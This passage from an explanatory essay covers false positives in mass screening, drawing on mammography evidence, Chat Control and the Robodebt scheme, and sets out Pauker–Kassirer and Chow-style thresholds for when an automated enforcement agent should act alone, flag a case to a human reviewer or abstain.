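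Negotiators are still working on permanent rules. Breyer (2026), a critic of the plans, reported with relief in *Chat Control 2.0 Trilogue Update* that talks in late September ended without a deal. The next round is due on 8 December. At least nine governments want to let services search for known images, new images and grooming (adults approaching children online to abuse them). Parliament wants searches only for known images, among specific users and with prior approval. Matching a file against a database, classifying a new picture and judging a conversation are separate tests, each with its own base rate and error rate. A good record in matching known images is therefore weak evidence that the other two tests are accurate.

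There is little evidence on whether mass scanning is proportionate. According to the anoni.net article, a representative of the German campaign group Digitale Gesellschaft said that the European Commission's own assessment of voluntary scanning gives no clear answer.

### How repeated checks add up

Message scanners and fraud agents check the same people again and again, while error rates usually describe a single check. If a test has specificity *s* and its errors are independent, the chance that it marks an honest account at least once in *n* checks is

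$$1 - s^n$$

At 99% specificity and one check a month, an honest account's chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11%. About 113,000 of the platform's 999,000 honest accounts would therefore be falsely flagged at least once. More frequent checks raise the figure quickly.

| Specificity of each check | Monthly checks | Weekly checks | Daily checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 11% | 41% | 97% |
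| 99.9% | 1.2% | 5% | 31% |
| 99.99% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 4% |

Running many different tests at once has the same effect. *The Other Side of Bayes* (Shaywitz, 2026) describes a calculation by Isaac Kohane, Daniel Masys and Russ Altman for a genetic panel equivalent to 10,000 independent tests. Each test wrongly flags only 0.01% of people, but more than 60% of those tested would have at least one false positive. An agent that checks hundreds of rules has a milder version of this problem.

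In practice, errors on the same account are rarely independent from month to month. A freelancer whose income jumps around in January will probably have the same pattern in February. In the extreme case, the test flags the same 1% of honest accounts every month, so the same 9,990 customers each get twelve false alarms a year. The total is still about 120,000 a year, but independent errors would spread those false alarms across many more customers, most of whom would get only one.

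Operators can check whether false alarms are independent or keep hitting the same customers by counting the honest accounts that have two or more in a year. If errors are independent, there would be about 6,000. If the platform counts far more than that, some customers have a lasting feature that repeatedly triggers false alarms. Operators can prevent this by recording why an investigator cleared an account and stopping the same feature from triggering another alarm. Checking less often wouldn't help those customers much, because the next check would probably flag them again.

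Ho, Bissell and colleagues (2022), in *Cumulative Probability of False-Positive Results After 10 Years of Screening*, used records from about 900,000 American women to estimate that 56% of women would have at least one false-positive recall over ten years of annual digital mammograms. With a mammogram every two years, the figure was 38%. If errors were independent, a false-alarm rate of about 8% per mammogram would produce the 56% figure over ten rounds. English women have far fewer mammograms. At the 3% false-recall rate from the NHS figures, seven rounds between the ages of 50 and 71 would give roughly 19%, again assuming independence.

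### Why the same test does better in some groups and years

A test's positive predictive value depends on the population being tested. Suppose 1% of the platform's new accounts are fraudulent but only 0.01% of its old ones. With the same sensitivity and specificity, 48% of the marked new accounts would be real frauds, compared with less than 1% of the marked old accounts. Averaging the predictive value across both groups would mislead anyone deciding what to do about either.

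The same is true of the polygraph. If one in six of the people tested were guilty, as might be the case after a theft from a room to which six people had keys, half of those who failed at the looser cut-off would be guilty. The test would then be of some use to the investigator, although it was almost useless for finding 10 spies among 10,000 staff.

Removing fraudulent accounts also lowers the test's predictive value. If the platform removes the 900 frauds its test finds, 100 remain. If 200 new ones appear before the next check, the base rate will have fallen from 0.1% to 0.03%, and only about 3% of marked accounts will be fraudulent, down from 8%. Staff who review these cases may think the test has broken, but the drop occurs because fewer accounts are fraudulent.

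Sensitivity and specificity can change as well. The National Research Council cites evidence that truthful members of stigmatised groups may show the bodily responses that examiners expect from liars. Such a group would have more false alarms even if its base rate were the same as everyone else's. With an enforcement agent, a new payment method or a change in benefit rules could suddenly make ordinary behaviour look unusual. An operator therefore needs separate estimates for important groups and new random samples from time to time.

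### Do mass searches for rare problems always backfire?

In *Can AI Break the (Mathematical) Law?*, Vera Wilde argues that mass screening is "doomed to fail under conditions of rarity, uncertainty, and secondary screening harms". Wilde starts from Bayes' rule, the arithmetic behind the platform and polygraph examples. Wilde adds that sorting the few real cases from the many false alarms costs money, does harm, and often leaves doubt about who was guilty or ill. The essay applies this argument to polygraphs, Chat Control, mammography, PSA testing and software that checks student essays for plagiarism.

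One reply is to use better tests, and Wilde accepts much of it. Michael Ribers and Hannes Ullrich simulated using machine learning to help Danish doctors decide who needed antibiotics for a urinary infection. In their simulation, overprescribing fell by about 15% to 20% while the number of treated infections stayed the same. This is consistent with Bayes' rule, which only describes what follows from a test of a given accuracy. A more accurate test can reduce both false alarms and missed cases, though the operator must still trade one off against the other.

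Wilde's more difficult objection is about how anyone would know that a test is better. The Danish doctors had laboratory results three days later, so the researchers could check whether each decision was right. Nobody may ever be able to do that for lie detection in real conditions. Enforcement decisions vary a lot in how easily they can be checked. A cardholder will usually tell the bank whether a payment was theirs, but a platform that closes an account for "suspected coordination" may never learn whether it was right.

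Shaywitz, a doctor who long worried about false positives, now puts more weight on staged testing. A positive result raises the probability of disease, and the next test starts from that higher probability. In an analysis from a Swedish prostate trial, a second blood test after a raised PSA result would have reduced MRI scans by 41% and biopsies by 28%, but delayed the detection of 4% of the clinically significant cancers. Earlier scans can also help. In a study of nearly 30,000 patients at one centre, specificity rose from under 30% to over 90% as the model received more of each patient's history, while sensitivity stayed around 90%. Shaywitz still wants prospective evidence that such methods leave patients better off.

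Wilde's conclusion seems too strong for searches with a quick and harmless follow-up. The payment platform's test marks about 11 honest accounts for each fraudulent one. If those customers only have to confirm a payment on their phones, many operators would reasonably accept that ratio, and so would most customers. The ratio is hard to defend if their accounts are frozen and an appeal takes three weeks. Message scanning is harder to justify on these grounds, because checking a false alarm may mean that a stranger looks at someone's private pictures.

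A follow-up also has to provide new information. Researchers once hoped that measuring how fast a man's PSA level rises would improve on measuring the level alone, but it added surprisingly little. An agent that runs the same model on nearly the same account data a day later will mostly repeat its first answer, including its mistakes.

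## Counting the harm of acting on false and on true detections

Error rates don't measure how much harm each error does. The payment platform's operator may know that its test flags 11 honest accounts for every fraudulent one, but to choose a threshold it also has to know what happens to those 11 customers and how much good it does to catch the fraudster. Breast screening researchers have argued since about 2000 over how the harms of screening compare with its benefits, and their answers still differ widely even though they have worked mostly from the same trials.

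### How many deaths mammography prevents

The best-known British estimate comes from the Independent UK Panel on Breast Cancer Screening (2012), led by the epidemiologist Michael Marmot. The panel calculated that inviting 10,000 women to screening for 20 years from age 50 prevents 43 deaths from breast cancer and causes 129 overdiagnoses. The panel thought this a significant benefit and wanted the programme to continue.

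Peter Gøtzsche and Karsten Juhl Jørgensen reached a much less favourable figure for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical trials. According to the summary in *What do Cochrane systematic reviews say about the clinical effectiveness of screening*, screening 2,000 women for ten years would save one from dying of breast cancer, lead to unnecessary treatment for ten healthy women, and cause 200 women significant distress from false alarms.

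Other estimates fall between or outside these. Løberg, Lousdal and colleagues (2015), in *Benefits and harms of mammography screening*, applied results from observational studies to British cancer rates. The US Preventive Services Task Force used six computer models for its *Breast Cancer* (2024). Wang, Sultana and colleagues (2023), in *Benefits and harms of breast cancer screening*, followed 41,330 Australian women. The table converts all five estimates to the same unit.

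| Estimate | What it covers | Deaths prevented per 10,000 women | Overdiagnoses per 10,000 women | Overdiagnoses per death prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane reviewers | 10 years of screening | 5 | 50 | 10 |
| Løberg and colleagues | Invitations for 20 years from age 50 | 20 to 30 | 150 | 5 to 7.5 |
| UK panel | Invitations for 20 years from age 50 | 43 | 129 | 3 |
| USPSTF models | Screening every two years from 50 to 74 | 67 | 120 | 1.8 |
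| Wang and colleagues | Women who attended, followed to age 85 | 200 | 250 | 1.25 |

Most of the gap between the two estimates comes from the period each covers, not from the choice of trials. The Cochrane reviewers assumed that screening cuts breast cancer deaths by 15%, after allowing for flaws in some trials. The UK panel pooled the trials without that adjustment and used 20%. That is only a third more than 15%, but the panel's estimate of 43 deaths prevented is almost nine times Cochrane's 5. The panel applied its 20% to more than two decades of deaths, which implies about 215 breast cancer deaths per 10,000 women without screening. The Cochrane figure implies about 33, because it covers ten years and doesn't assume that the benefit continues beyond the trials' follow-up.

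Percentages can mislead even when everyone agrees on the counts. In a Norwegian example from Løberg and colleagues, the same number of overdiagnosed cancers is 19%, 27% or 45.5% of expected cancers, depending on whether the expected cancers are counted up to age 99, 79 or 69. The same 54 prevented deaths come to 8%, 11% or 16%. Someone promoting screening can make it look better by dividing the prevented deaths by the smallest expected total and the overdiagnoses by the largest.

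The length of follow-up matters as much. By age 60, screened women in the Australian cohort had 9 more cancer diagnoses and 1 fewer death per 1,000. By age 85, they had 25 more diagnoses and 20 fewer deaths. Some of the extra early diagnoses were of cancers that doctors would have found later anyway, and the reduction in deaths took longer to appear, as in the prostate trials.

The Australian figures are probably too favourable, though, because they compare women who attended screening with women who didn't, and attenders tend to be healthier and better off. The study found that attenders had a 58% lower risk of dying from breast cancer. Løberg and colleagues describe how researchers reanalysed a randomised trial in Malmö by comparing the screening histories of women who had died of breast cancer with those of living women. The reanalysis also found a 58% reduction, while the trial itself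 had found 4%. An operator that compares customers who completed an identity check with customers who ignored it will make the same mistake.

Researchers also disagree about which deaths to count. None of the randomised trials found that screening reduced deaths from all causes, although Løberg and colleagues argue that trials with 660,000 women should have been able to detect a 2% fall. Treating overdiagnosed cancers may cause some deaths that offset those prevented. In enforcement, the equivalent of deaths from all causes is total loss from fraud, including fraud that moves elsewhere. Operators rarely measure this total.

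### The extra decade from 40 to 50

In 2024 the US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) recommended mammograms every two years from age 40. Previously, it had left the decision to individual women in their forties. The task force used models to estimate the lifetime effects of the change per 1,000 women.

| | From 50 to 74 | From 40 to 74 |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 11,208 | 16,116 |
| Breast cancer deaths prevented | 6.7 | 8.2 |
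| False positives | 873 | 1,376 |
| Overdiagnoses | 12 | 14 |

The median gain across the models is 1.3 deaths prevented, which differs from 8.2 minus 6.7 because it is the median of each model's own difference. Screening from 50 causes about 130 false alarms per death prevented, while the extra decade causes about 390. An average over the whole programme would hide this difference, so an operator considering a lower threshold should weigh the harms and benefits of the additional cases separately.

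The estimates are uncertain. Across the models, overdiagnoses for screening from 40 to 74 range from 4 to 37. The trials of women aged 39 to 49 found 8% fewer breast cancer deaths, with an interval that includes no effect. Steven Woloshin, a physician at Dartmouth, and colleagues criticized the draft recommendation in 2023. According to The Hospitalist, they objected that the modellers assumed a 25% reduction in deaths, compared with 16% in all the trials combined and 13% in the more reliable ones. They put a woman's ten-year risk of dying from breast cancer in her forties at 0.31% without screening and 0.23% with it, which already implies a reduction of about a quarter. With the 13% reduction, screening would prevent only about 0.4 deaths per 1,000 women, while 36% of women would have at least one false alarm.

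USPSTF replied that trials had already established that mammography works, and that USPSTF had used models to estimate the size of the effect. It also pointed to rising breast cancer rates among women in their forties. According to Radiology Business, the American College of Radiology instead argues that the old trials used outdated film and included too few women in their forties to measure deaths. The American College of Physicians (ACP, 2026) nevertheless advises routine screening only from age 50, and a conversation with a doctor before then.

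Better data would settle part of this argument, but not whether 390 false alarms are an acceptable price for one life.

### What a false alarm does to people

Løberg and colleagues cite Swedish research in which, six months after a false positive, doctors had cleared only 64% of the women. Clearing them all took two years. Another study found psychological harm at least three years after screening. In British data, 2.3% of women with a false positive had surgery to remove a lump.

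False alarms also discourage people from later screening. *False-Positive Results and Return to Screening Mammography* (Miglioretti, 2024) covers more than a million American women and reports that, after a clear mammogram, 77% came back for another within 30 months.

| Result of the previous mammogram | Returned within 30 months |
|---|---|
| Clear | 77% |
| False positive with a biopsy recommended | 67% |
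| False positive with a repeat mammogram in six months | 61% |
| The same six-month advice twice in a row | 56% |

The study wasn't a randomised experiment, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Still, a biopsy recommendation discouraged fewer women than advice to wait six months did, perhaps because a biopsy gives a definite answer. Doctors usually advise the wait for findings they consider probably benign. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites data in which only 0.39% of such findings turned out to be cancer within two years, close to the ordinary rate. A watch list of mildly suspicious customers could do similar harm with as little justification.

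The women who stay away also have a greater need for screening than most. *Breast Cancer Incidence After a False-Positive Mammography Result* found a raised risk of breast cancer for up to 20 years after a false positive. *Predictors of re-attendance at biennial screening mammography following a false positive referral* cites lower attendance after false alarms in the Netherlands, Britain and Canada too. A benefits agency should expect false detections to deter claimants in a similar way, and those deterred may be the ones who most need the money.

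### Robodebt

Few enforcement operators have studied their false alarms this closely. Much of the best evidence comes from Robodebt, a scheme the Australian government ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover supposed overpayments of benefits. Its computers, which didn't use machine learning, took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the 26 fortnights of the year and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight.

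Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other six months. Her income averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the year, so she appears to have hidden income when she truthfully reported none. Averaging was therefore least reliable for people with irregular work, who are also especially likely to need benefits. People who received a letter then had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

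In November 2019 the government conceded in court that averaging alone could not establish a debt. When Justice Bernard Murphy approved a class-action settlement in 2021, he put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from some 433,000 people. About 381,000 of them had paid a total of A$751 million. In 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Witnesses described anxiety, money troubles and the shame of being treated as cheats. Two mothers gave evidence about sons who had taken their own lives after receiving debt notices. The scheme was meant to save money, but the commission reported that it saved about A$406 million and cost about A$971 million.

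A royal commission mostly hears from people who suffered badly, so its evidence is a better guide to the kinds of harm that occur than to how often they occur. The payments give a clearer picture of frequency. Most people paid at least part of a debt that the government had no lawful basis to claim, and a manager looking only at recoveries would have counted each payment as a success.

### Drawing up the enforcement account

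At its very high cut-off, the payment platform suspends 400 accounts, 300 of them fraudulent. The breakdown below is invented, but an operator could produce a real one by following up a random sample of suspended accounts for a year.

| What happened after the suspension | Accounts |
|---|---|
| Fraud: the suspension stopped a loss | 210 |
| Fraud: the thief had already emptied or abandoned the account | 90 |
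| Honest: cleared in two days, after hours of finding documents | 60 |
| Honest: cleared after missing rent or wages | 25 |
| Honest: never appealed and lost the account | 15 |

Only 210 of the 400 suspensions did any good. The 90 late ones were needless, but the harm was mostly wasted staff time rather than the missed bill that a stopped benefit can cause. The 15 customers who never appealed are easy to miss. Unless someone investigates, the platform's records will wrongly list them as fraudsters, and the difficulty of appealing will make the platform look more accurate than it is.

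Some harms need longer follow-up to measure. A shop may lose suppliers after a platform freezes its account for a week, and a person may lose a job after an agency reports them for fraud, even if the agency withdraws the report. Appeals take up staff time that could go to investigating real cases. Customers who hear about mistakes may leave. Any comparison of harms prevented and harms caused should cover the same people over the same period. Comparing losses prevented over a year with complaints received in a week would repeat the worst mistakes made in the mammography debate.

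### Consent, deterrence and evasion

Plutynski's *Safe or Sorry?* (2017) compares screening to a contract in which everyone takes part to reduce the overall risk, though few will gain. Honest customers on a platform with a fraud agent are in a somewhat similar arrangement, since less fraud can mean lower fees. But nobody asked them to agree to it, and a customer whose wages the platform freezes bears far more than a fair share of the burden. Compensation would shift some of that burden to those who benefit. It would also charge the operator for its false alarms, which it might otherwise never see.

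Enforcement can also deter, a benefit that screening lacks. An agent may prevent violations by people it never catches, and a count of stopped frauds leaves out these prevented violations. An operator could measure this effect by announcing checks in some randomly chosen regions and then investigating random samples in every region. But false alarms weaken deterrence, because a claimant who expects a debt notice whether or not she reports her income correctly has less reason to report it correctly.

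Evasion reduces the benefit of acting on true detections. A thief who loses one account may soon open another or move to a competitor. If the thief moves, the first platform's losses fall, but total fraud may stay the same. As professional fraudsters adapt, the agent may also catch fewer of them and more people who are careless or unlucky. An estimate of the benefit made at launch would then be too high.

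### Ten guilty people for one innocent

Criminal law has an old principle that punishing an innocent person is far worse than letting a guilty one go. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is "better that ten guilty persons escape, than that one innocent suffer". Benjamin Franklin later put the number at a hundred.

Raising the payment platform's cut-off from high to very high lets 300 more frauds through and spares about 900 honest customers. Blackstone would presumably have accepted that exchange at once, since he was willing to let ten guilty people go to spare one innocent person.

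The objection to the ratio is that it leaves out victims. Some of the guilty who escape will offend again, and the people they harm are innocent too. The philosopher Larry Laudan argued that a strict standard of proof can therefore cause more innocent suffering than it prevents. This objection is serious for an agent that looks for child abuse or the theft of savings. One reply is that an authority is more responsible for harm it inflicts than for harm it fails to stop. Another is that catching the guilty protects future victims only if the sanction works, and some offenders may evade it.

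Blackstone also proposed his ten-to-one ratio for a legal system that hanged people. That ratio seems too cautious for holding a payment that a customer can release by tapping a phone, and may not be cautious enough for an accusation of child abuse. It makes more sense to choose a separate ratio for each consequence than to use one for everything an agent does.

### Why data cannot supply the weights

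Inductive risk is philosophers' term for the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't avoid value judgements, because deciding how much evidence is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and leave the decision to policymakers.

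Jeffrey's division of labour is a sensible way to organise an enforcement team. Data scientists estimate how likely a violation is, and someone accountable for the consequences decides what probability justifies a suspension. Separating the two roles also stops a fraud team from hiding its preferences in a score.

Researchers make value judgments before they have a probability to report. Heather Douglas argued this about how scientists classify their data, and Plutynski applies the argument to mammography, where researchers must decide whether abnormal cells confined to a milk duct count as cancer, and whether to measure survival after diagnosis or deaths. Survival can mislead badly. If one twin learns of a cancer at 65 and the other learns of the same cancer at 70, early diagnosis seems to add five years of survival even if both die at 75. Plutynski also notes that radiologists have an interest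 in believing that screening works. Members of a fraud team have a similar interest, and would find it hard to accept that many of their confirmed cases needed no action.

The choice of what a model predicts can greatly affect the rate of overdiagnosis among the people it flags. In *An Economic Approach to Machine Learning in Health Policy*, Daysal, Mullainathan and colleagues (2024) used Danish health records to train one model to predict which women would have an abnormal mammogram and another to predict which would have an invasive tumour found by screening. The two models were about equally good at predicting their own targets, but among the women each rated as high-risk, the estimated overdiagnosis rate was 61% for the first model and 32% for the second.

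Most enforcement agents probably have a target closer to the first, such as "an investigator confirmed a violation", because that is what the records contain. A model trained on such records will find more of whatever investigators used to confirm, including late forms and other breaches that harmed nobody. Raising the cut-off won't fix this, since the model may give those cases its highest scores. Whoever sets the weights therefore also needs to help choose what the agent learns to predict.

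## Calculating when to act alone, flag or abstain

Once the people accountable for an agent have put rough weights on the harm it prevents and the harm it causes, they can calculate its action thresholds with a few lines of algebra. Doctors have had the same algebra since the 1970s for deciding when to treat a patient who might be ill.

### Acting compared with doing nothing

Let *p* be the probability that a case is a real violation. Let *B* be the benefit of acting on a real violation and *H* the harm of acting on an innocent person, each compared with doing nothing. The expected value of acting is

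$$pB - (1-p)H$$

Doing nothing has a value of zero, so acting is better when

$$p > \frac{H}{B+H}$$

Suppose stopping a fraud has a benefit (*B*) of 10 units and wrongly suspending an honest customer does 90 units of harm (*H*). The threshold is 90/(90 + 10), or 0.90. If an operator suspends ten accounts that each have a 90% chance of being fraudulent, on average it stops nine frauds, for a gain of 90, and suspends one honest customer, for a loss of 90. Only the ratio of *H* to *B* matters, so an *H* of 9 and a *B* of 1 would give the same threshold.

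The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published this rule for medical treatment in 1975. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (Böttcher and Felder, 2025) traces the underlying calculation to an 1884 paper by Peirce on the profit from predicting tornadoes.

*B* and *p* have to refer to the same event. If *p* is the probability that a customer committed fraud, *B* has to be the average benefit of suspending a fraudster, including those whom a suspension no longer stops. In the earlier breakdown of 400 suspensions, only 210 of the 300 fraud cases involved a loss that the suspension prevented. If each prevented loss is worth 10, the average benefit is 7 and the threshold rises to 0.93. But if *p* is the probability of a preventable loss, it already accounts for suspensions that prevent nothing, and the operator shouldn't also reduce *B* for them. Djulbegovic, Hozo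 and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, warn of this double counting in medicine, where doctors sometimes define a disease by the event that treatment is meant to prevent, such as a second blood clot.

### Adding a human reviewer

Doctors can also order a test before deciding. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) adds this option and sets out two thresholds. The doctor neither tests nor treats below the "testing" threshold, treats without testing above the "test-treatment" threshold, and in between tests and follows the result. For an enforcement agent, human review takes the place of the test.

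Suppose a review costs *c*. The reviewer confirms a share *s* of real violations (the reviewer's sensitivity) and clears a share *q* of innocent people (the reviewer's specificity), and the operator acts only on confirmed cases. The expected value of flagging a case is

$$psB - (1-p)(1-q)H - c$$

The first term is the benefit from violations the reviewer confirms, and the second is the harm to innocent people the reviewer wrongly confirms. Flagging beats abstaining when the whole expression is above zero, which happens when

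$$p > \frac{c + (1-q)H}{sB + (1-q)H}$$

Acting alone saves the cost of the review and catches the violations that the reviewer would have missed. It also gives up the reviewer's chance to clear innocent people. Comparing the two expected values shows that acting alone beats flagging when

$$p > \frac{qH - c}{(1-s)B + qH}$$

With *B* = 10, *H* = 90, *c* = 1, *s* = 0.90 and *q* = 0.95, the lower threshold is 5.5/13.5, or about 0.41, and the upper one is 84.5/86.5, or about 0.98. The agent should abstain below 0.41, flag between 0.41 and 0.98, and act alone above 0.98.

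| Probability of a violation | Value of abstaining | Value of flagging | Value of acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | **0** | −4.4 | −82.0 |
| 50% | 0 | **1.3** | −40.0 |
| 90% | 0 | **6.7** | 0 |
| 95% | 0 | **7.3** | 5.0 |
| 99% | 0 | 7.9 | **9.0** |

At 95% probability, acting alone does more good than harm, but flagging does better still. Having a competent reviewer therefore raises the threshold for acting alone from 0.90 to 0.98. If an operator can't afford reviewers, 0.90 is the correct threshold given that constraint, but more honest customers will be wrongly penalized than if a reviewer checked the cases between 0.90 and 0.98.

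Computer scientists separately arrived at a similar rule. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) worked out when a pattern recognition system should decline to classify an input. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a two-class version in which a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and declining has a loss of *c*. The system answers "yes" if the probability is above 1 − *c*, "no" if it is below *c*, and declines in between. At *c* = 0.2, it would answer only above 80% or below 20%. The two enforcement formulas reduce to Chow's rule if the reviewer is perfect and both kinds of error are equally bad. Few enforcement decisions meet either condition, but in enforcement too, the system only has to place a case on the correct side of a cut-off. If the agent would flag a case at either 60% or 70%, it doesn't need to distinguish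 between the two.

### When the middle range disappears

The range in which flagging is best depends on the reviewer. The table keeps *B* at 10 and *H* at 90.

| Reviewer | Cost per case | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flag above | Act alone above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 1 | 90% | 95% | 0.41 | 0.98 |
| Perfect | 1 | 100% | 100% | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| Free but fallible | 0 | 90% | 95% | 0.33 | 0.99 |
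| Costly | 5 | 90% | 95% | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Very costly | 8 | 90% | 95% | never | 0.90 |

A free reviewer would lower the flagging threshold only from 0.41 to 0.33, while a perfect one would lower it to 0.10. Most of the difference comes from the 5% of innocent people whose flags the fallible reviewer wrongly confirms. If the reviewer's specificity were 99%, the threshold would be 0.19. An operator with money to spend on review would probably do better to give reviewers more time per case than to hire cheaper ones.

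A review is worth most when the case is exactly at the threshold for acting without one, here 0.90, because that is where the operator is least sure what to do. Böttcher and Felder derive the same result for medical tests. If a review costs more than it is worth even there, it isn't worth doing anywhere. The middle range therefore disappears when

$$c \geq (s + q - 1)\,\frac{BH}{B+H}$$

In the example, the limit is 0.85 × 9, or 7.65. The range can also disappear if the reviewer is inaccurate. A reviewer who confirms everything has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%, so the right-hand side is zero and even a free review adds nothing.

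The formulas assume that a review doesn't reduce the benefit of acting. If a thief can take half the money while the case waits for review, a confirmed fraud is worth 5 instead of 10. The agent should then flag between 0.61 and 0.93 and act alone above 0.93. The formulas also assume that the reviewer is equally accurate at every score. This is optimistic, because an honest account that looks very suspicious to the agent will often look suspicious to a person too.

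Medical tests follow the same pattern. UCSF's *Dichotomous tests* (2018), another chapter of Newman and Kohn's textbook, considers a bedside flu test that is 75% sensitive and 95% specific. Treating someone who has flu brings a net benefit of $100, and treating someone who doesn't wastes $60. Without a test, a doctor should treat when the probability of flu is above 37.5%. A free test is worth using when that probability is between 4% and 70%, and a test that costs $10 is worth using when it is between 17% and 57%.

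### What the payment platform should do

On the payment platform, an account that the test marks has about an 8% chance of being fraudulent. That is far below 0.90, so the agent shouldn't suspend marked accounts on its own. It is also below 0.41, so sending them to human reviewers isn't worthwhile either.

Reviewing all 10,890 marked accounts would confirm 810 frauds, worth 8,100 units. It would also get about 500 honest customers suspended, at a cost of roughly 45,000 units, and the reviews would cost another 10,890. Even after a reviewer confirms a case, the probability of fraud is only 62%, which is too low to justify a suspension. A perfect reviewer would stop all 900 frauds, worth 9,000 units, but the reviews would cost more than that.

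According to a book from the US National Academies, a test is useful only if its result can move the probability of disease across the treatment threshold. In the book's example, a patient has a 98% probability of disease after an abnormal exercise test and a 76% probability after a normal one. Many doctors would treat at either probability, so they would gain little from the test.

The platform's scores are more useful at the very high cut-off, where 300 of the 400 accounts (75%) are fraudulent. This puts them in the flagging range. Suspending all 400 without review would do 6,000 units of net harm, while flagging them would do 1,850 units of net good. Between the high and very high cut-offs, 300 of about 1,200 accounts (25%) are fraudulent, so the agent should abstain. With these weights, the agent in the earlier example, which suspended the top 400 accounts by itself and sent 10,490 to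 reviewers, would do about 55,600 units of net harm.

A fraud team will find it hard to accept a policy that leaves 730 of the 1,000 frauds in place. No cut-off can fix this, because the platform doesn't have strong enough evidence about the remaining accounts.

Odds make it easier to see how much more evidence is needed. Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't, so a probability of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1. A test result multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely that result is from a violator than from an innocent person. The platform's test marks 90% of fraudulent accounts and 1% of honest ones, so the likelihood ratio of a positive result is 90.

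At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the odds of fraud start at 1 to 999. To raise them to 9 to 1, a violator must be about 9,000 times (9 × 999) as likely as an innocent person to produce the evidence. The test gives a ratio of 90, about a hundredth of what the agent needs.

| Response | Threshold | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|
| Flag to the reviewer | 0.41 | about 690 |
| Act without review, if no reviewer exists | 0.90 | about 9,000 |
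| Act without review, although a reviewer is available | 0.98 | about 42,000 |

### Why the scores must be calibrated

The formulas work only if about 98% of cases with a score of 98% are real violations. Many systems produce scores between 0 and 1 that look like probabilities but aren't. If a vendor calculated the scores from data in which half the accounts are fraudulent, every account the platform's test marks will score 99% instead of 8%, and an agent that acts on that score will suspend all 10,890 of them without review.

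A model can rank cases well and still give the wrong probabilities. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine dividing every prediction of a prostate cancer model by 10. The men would stay in the same order of risk, so the usual measure of ranking wouldn't change. But a man with a 40% risk would hear that his risk was 4% and would probably decide against a biopsy.

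A constant bias in the scores has the same effect as moving the threshold. An agent that overstates every probability by five percentage points and acts alone at a score of 98% is acting at a true probability of 93%. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* showed that Chow's rule also fails to give the best balance between errors and rejected cases when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed separate thresholds for different classes. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) analysed language-model agents that can hand over a task partway through their reasoning. According to Shaikh's proof, the calibration of an agent's estimate of its own success limits its avoidable loss. Shaikh concludes that better calibration matters more than a smarter system for routing tasks, and that the main failure is a prediction that is "confidently wrong".

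Operators can check calibration by investigating a random sample of cases from each range of scores. This is hardest near the upper threshold, where the difference between a safe agent and a harmful one is small. Acting alone above 0.98 requires that no more than about 2.3% of the cases involve innocent people. If investigators fully check 130 random cases from that range and find no innocent people, the operator can be reasonably confident that the true share is below this limit. If they find one, they need a larger sample. Operators have to use cases from their own platform and repeat the check when the base rate changes.

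### Comparing policies when people disagree about the harm

Decision curves let a fraud manager and a consumer advocate compare policies even if they never agree on *H*. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced the method in 2006 in *Decision curve analysis*. They reasoned that the probability at which a patient would choose treatment shows how the patient weighs a false positive against a missed case. A doctor who would do at most 10 biopsies to find one aggressive prostate cancer has a threshold of 10%, and in effect considers missing such a cancer nine times as bad as doing an unnecessary biopsy.

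The method turns each threshold into an exchange rate *w*, the odds at that threshold, which equals *H*/*B*. It then calculates a policy's net benefit:

$$\text{sensitivity} \times \text{base rate} - (1-\text{specificity}) \times (1-\text{base rate}) \times w$$

The result is in units of true positives. A decision curve plots it over a range of thresholds and compares it with acting on everyone and acting on no one. The table does the same for four policies on the payment platform, per million accounts. For the policy that uses reviewers, it also subtracts the cost of each review, set at a tenth of the benefit of a stopped fraud.

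| Harm of a wrong suspension, relative to the benefit of stopping a fraud | Suspend 10,890 | Suspend 1,599 | Suspend 400 | Flag 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 (threshold 2%) | **700** | 580 | 298 | 230 |
| 1/10 (threshold 9%) | −99 | **500** | 290 | 230 |
| Equal (threshold 50%) | −9,090 | −399 | 200 | **225** |
| 9 times (threshold 90%) | −89,010 | −8,391 | −600 | **185** |

Doing nothing always scores zero. Suspending all the marked accounts scores best only if a wrong suspension does a fiftieth as much harm as stopping a fraud does good. That might be true of asking customers to confirm a payment, but hardly of freezing their money. If the manager thinks the harm and the good are about equal, and the advocate thinks the harm is nine times greater, both should still prefer to flag the top 400 accounts, so they can choose a policy without settling their disagreement about *H*.

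Vickers and colleagues insist that people first agree on a reasonable range of thresholds, based on the harms, and only then check whether one policy is best across the whole range. A common mistake is to find the part of the curve where a model does well and take the threshold from there. A fraud team that did this would be basing the weight it gives to an honest customer's trouble on where its software performs well.

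Decision curves also reveal poor calibration. A 2023 follow-up with the same main title, *Decision curve analysis*, describes a study of two models that predict which men with a raised PSA level have prostate cancer. The model that ranked men better, with an accuracy index of 0.67 against 0.61, was somewhat miscalibrated. Vickers and colleagues report that one model in the study did worse than giving every man a biopsy, because it underestimated the risk. A buyer who compared only the accuracy indexes would not have seen this.

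### Whether language models escalate at the right point

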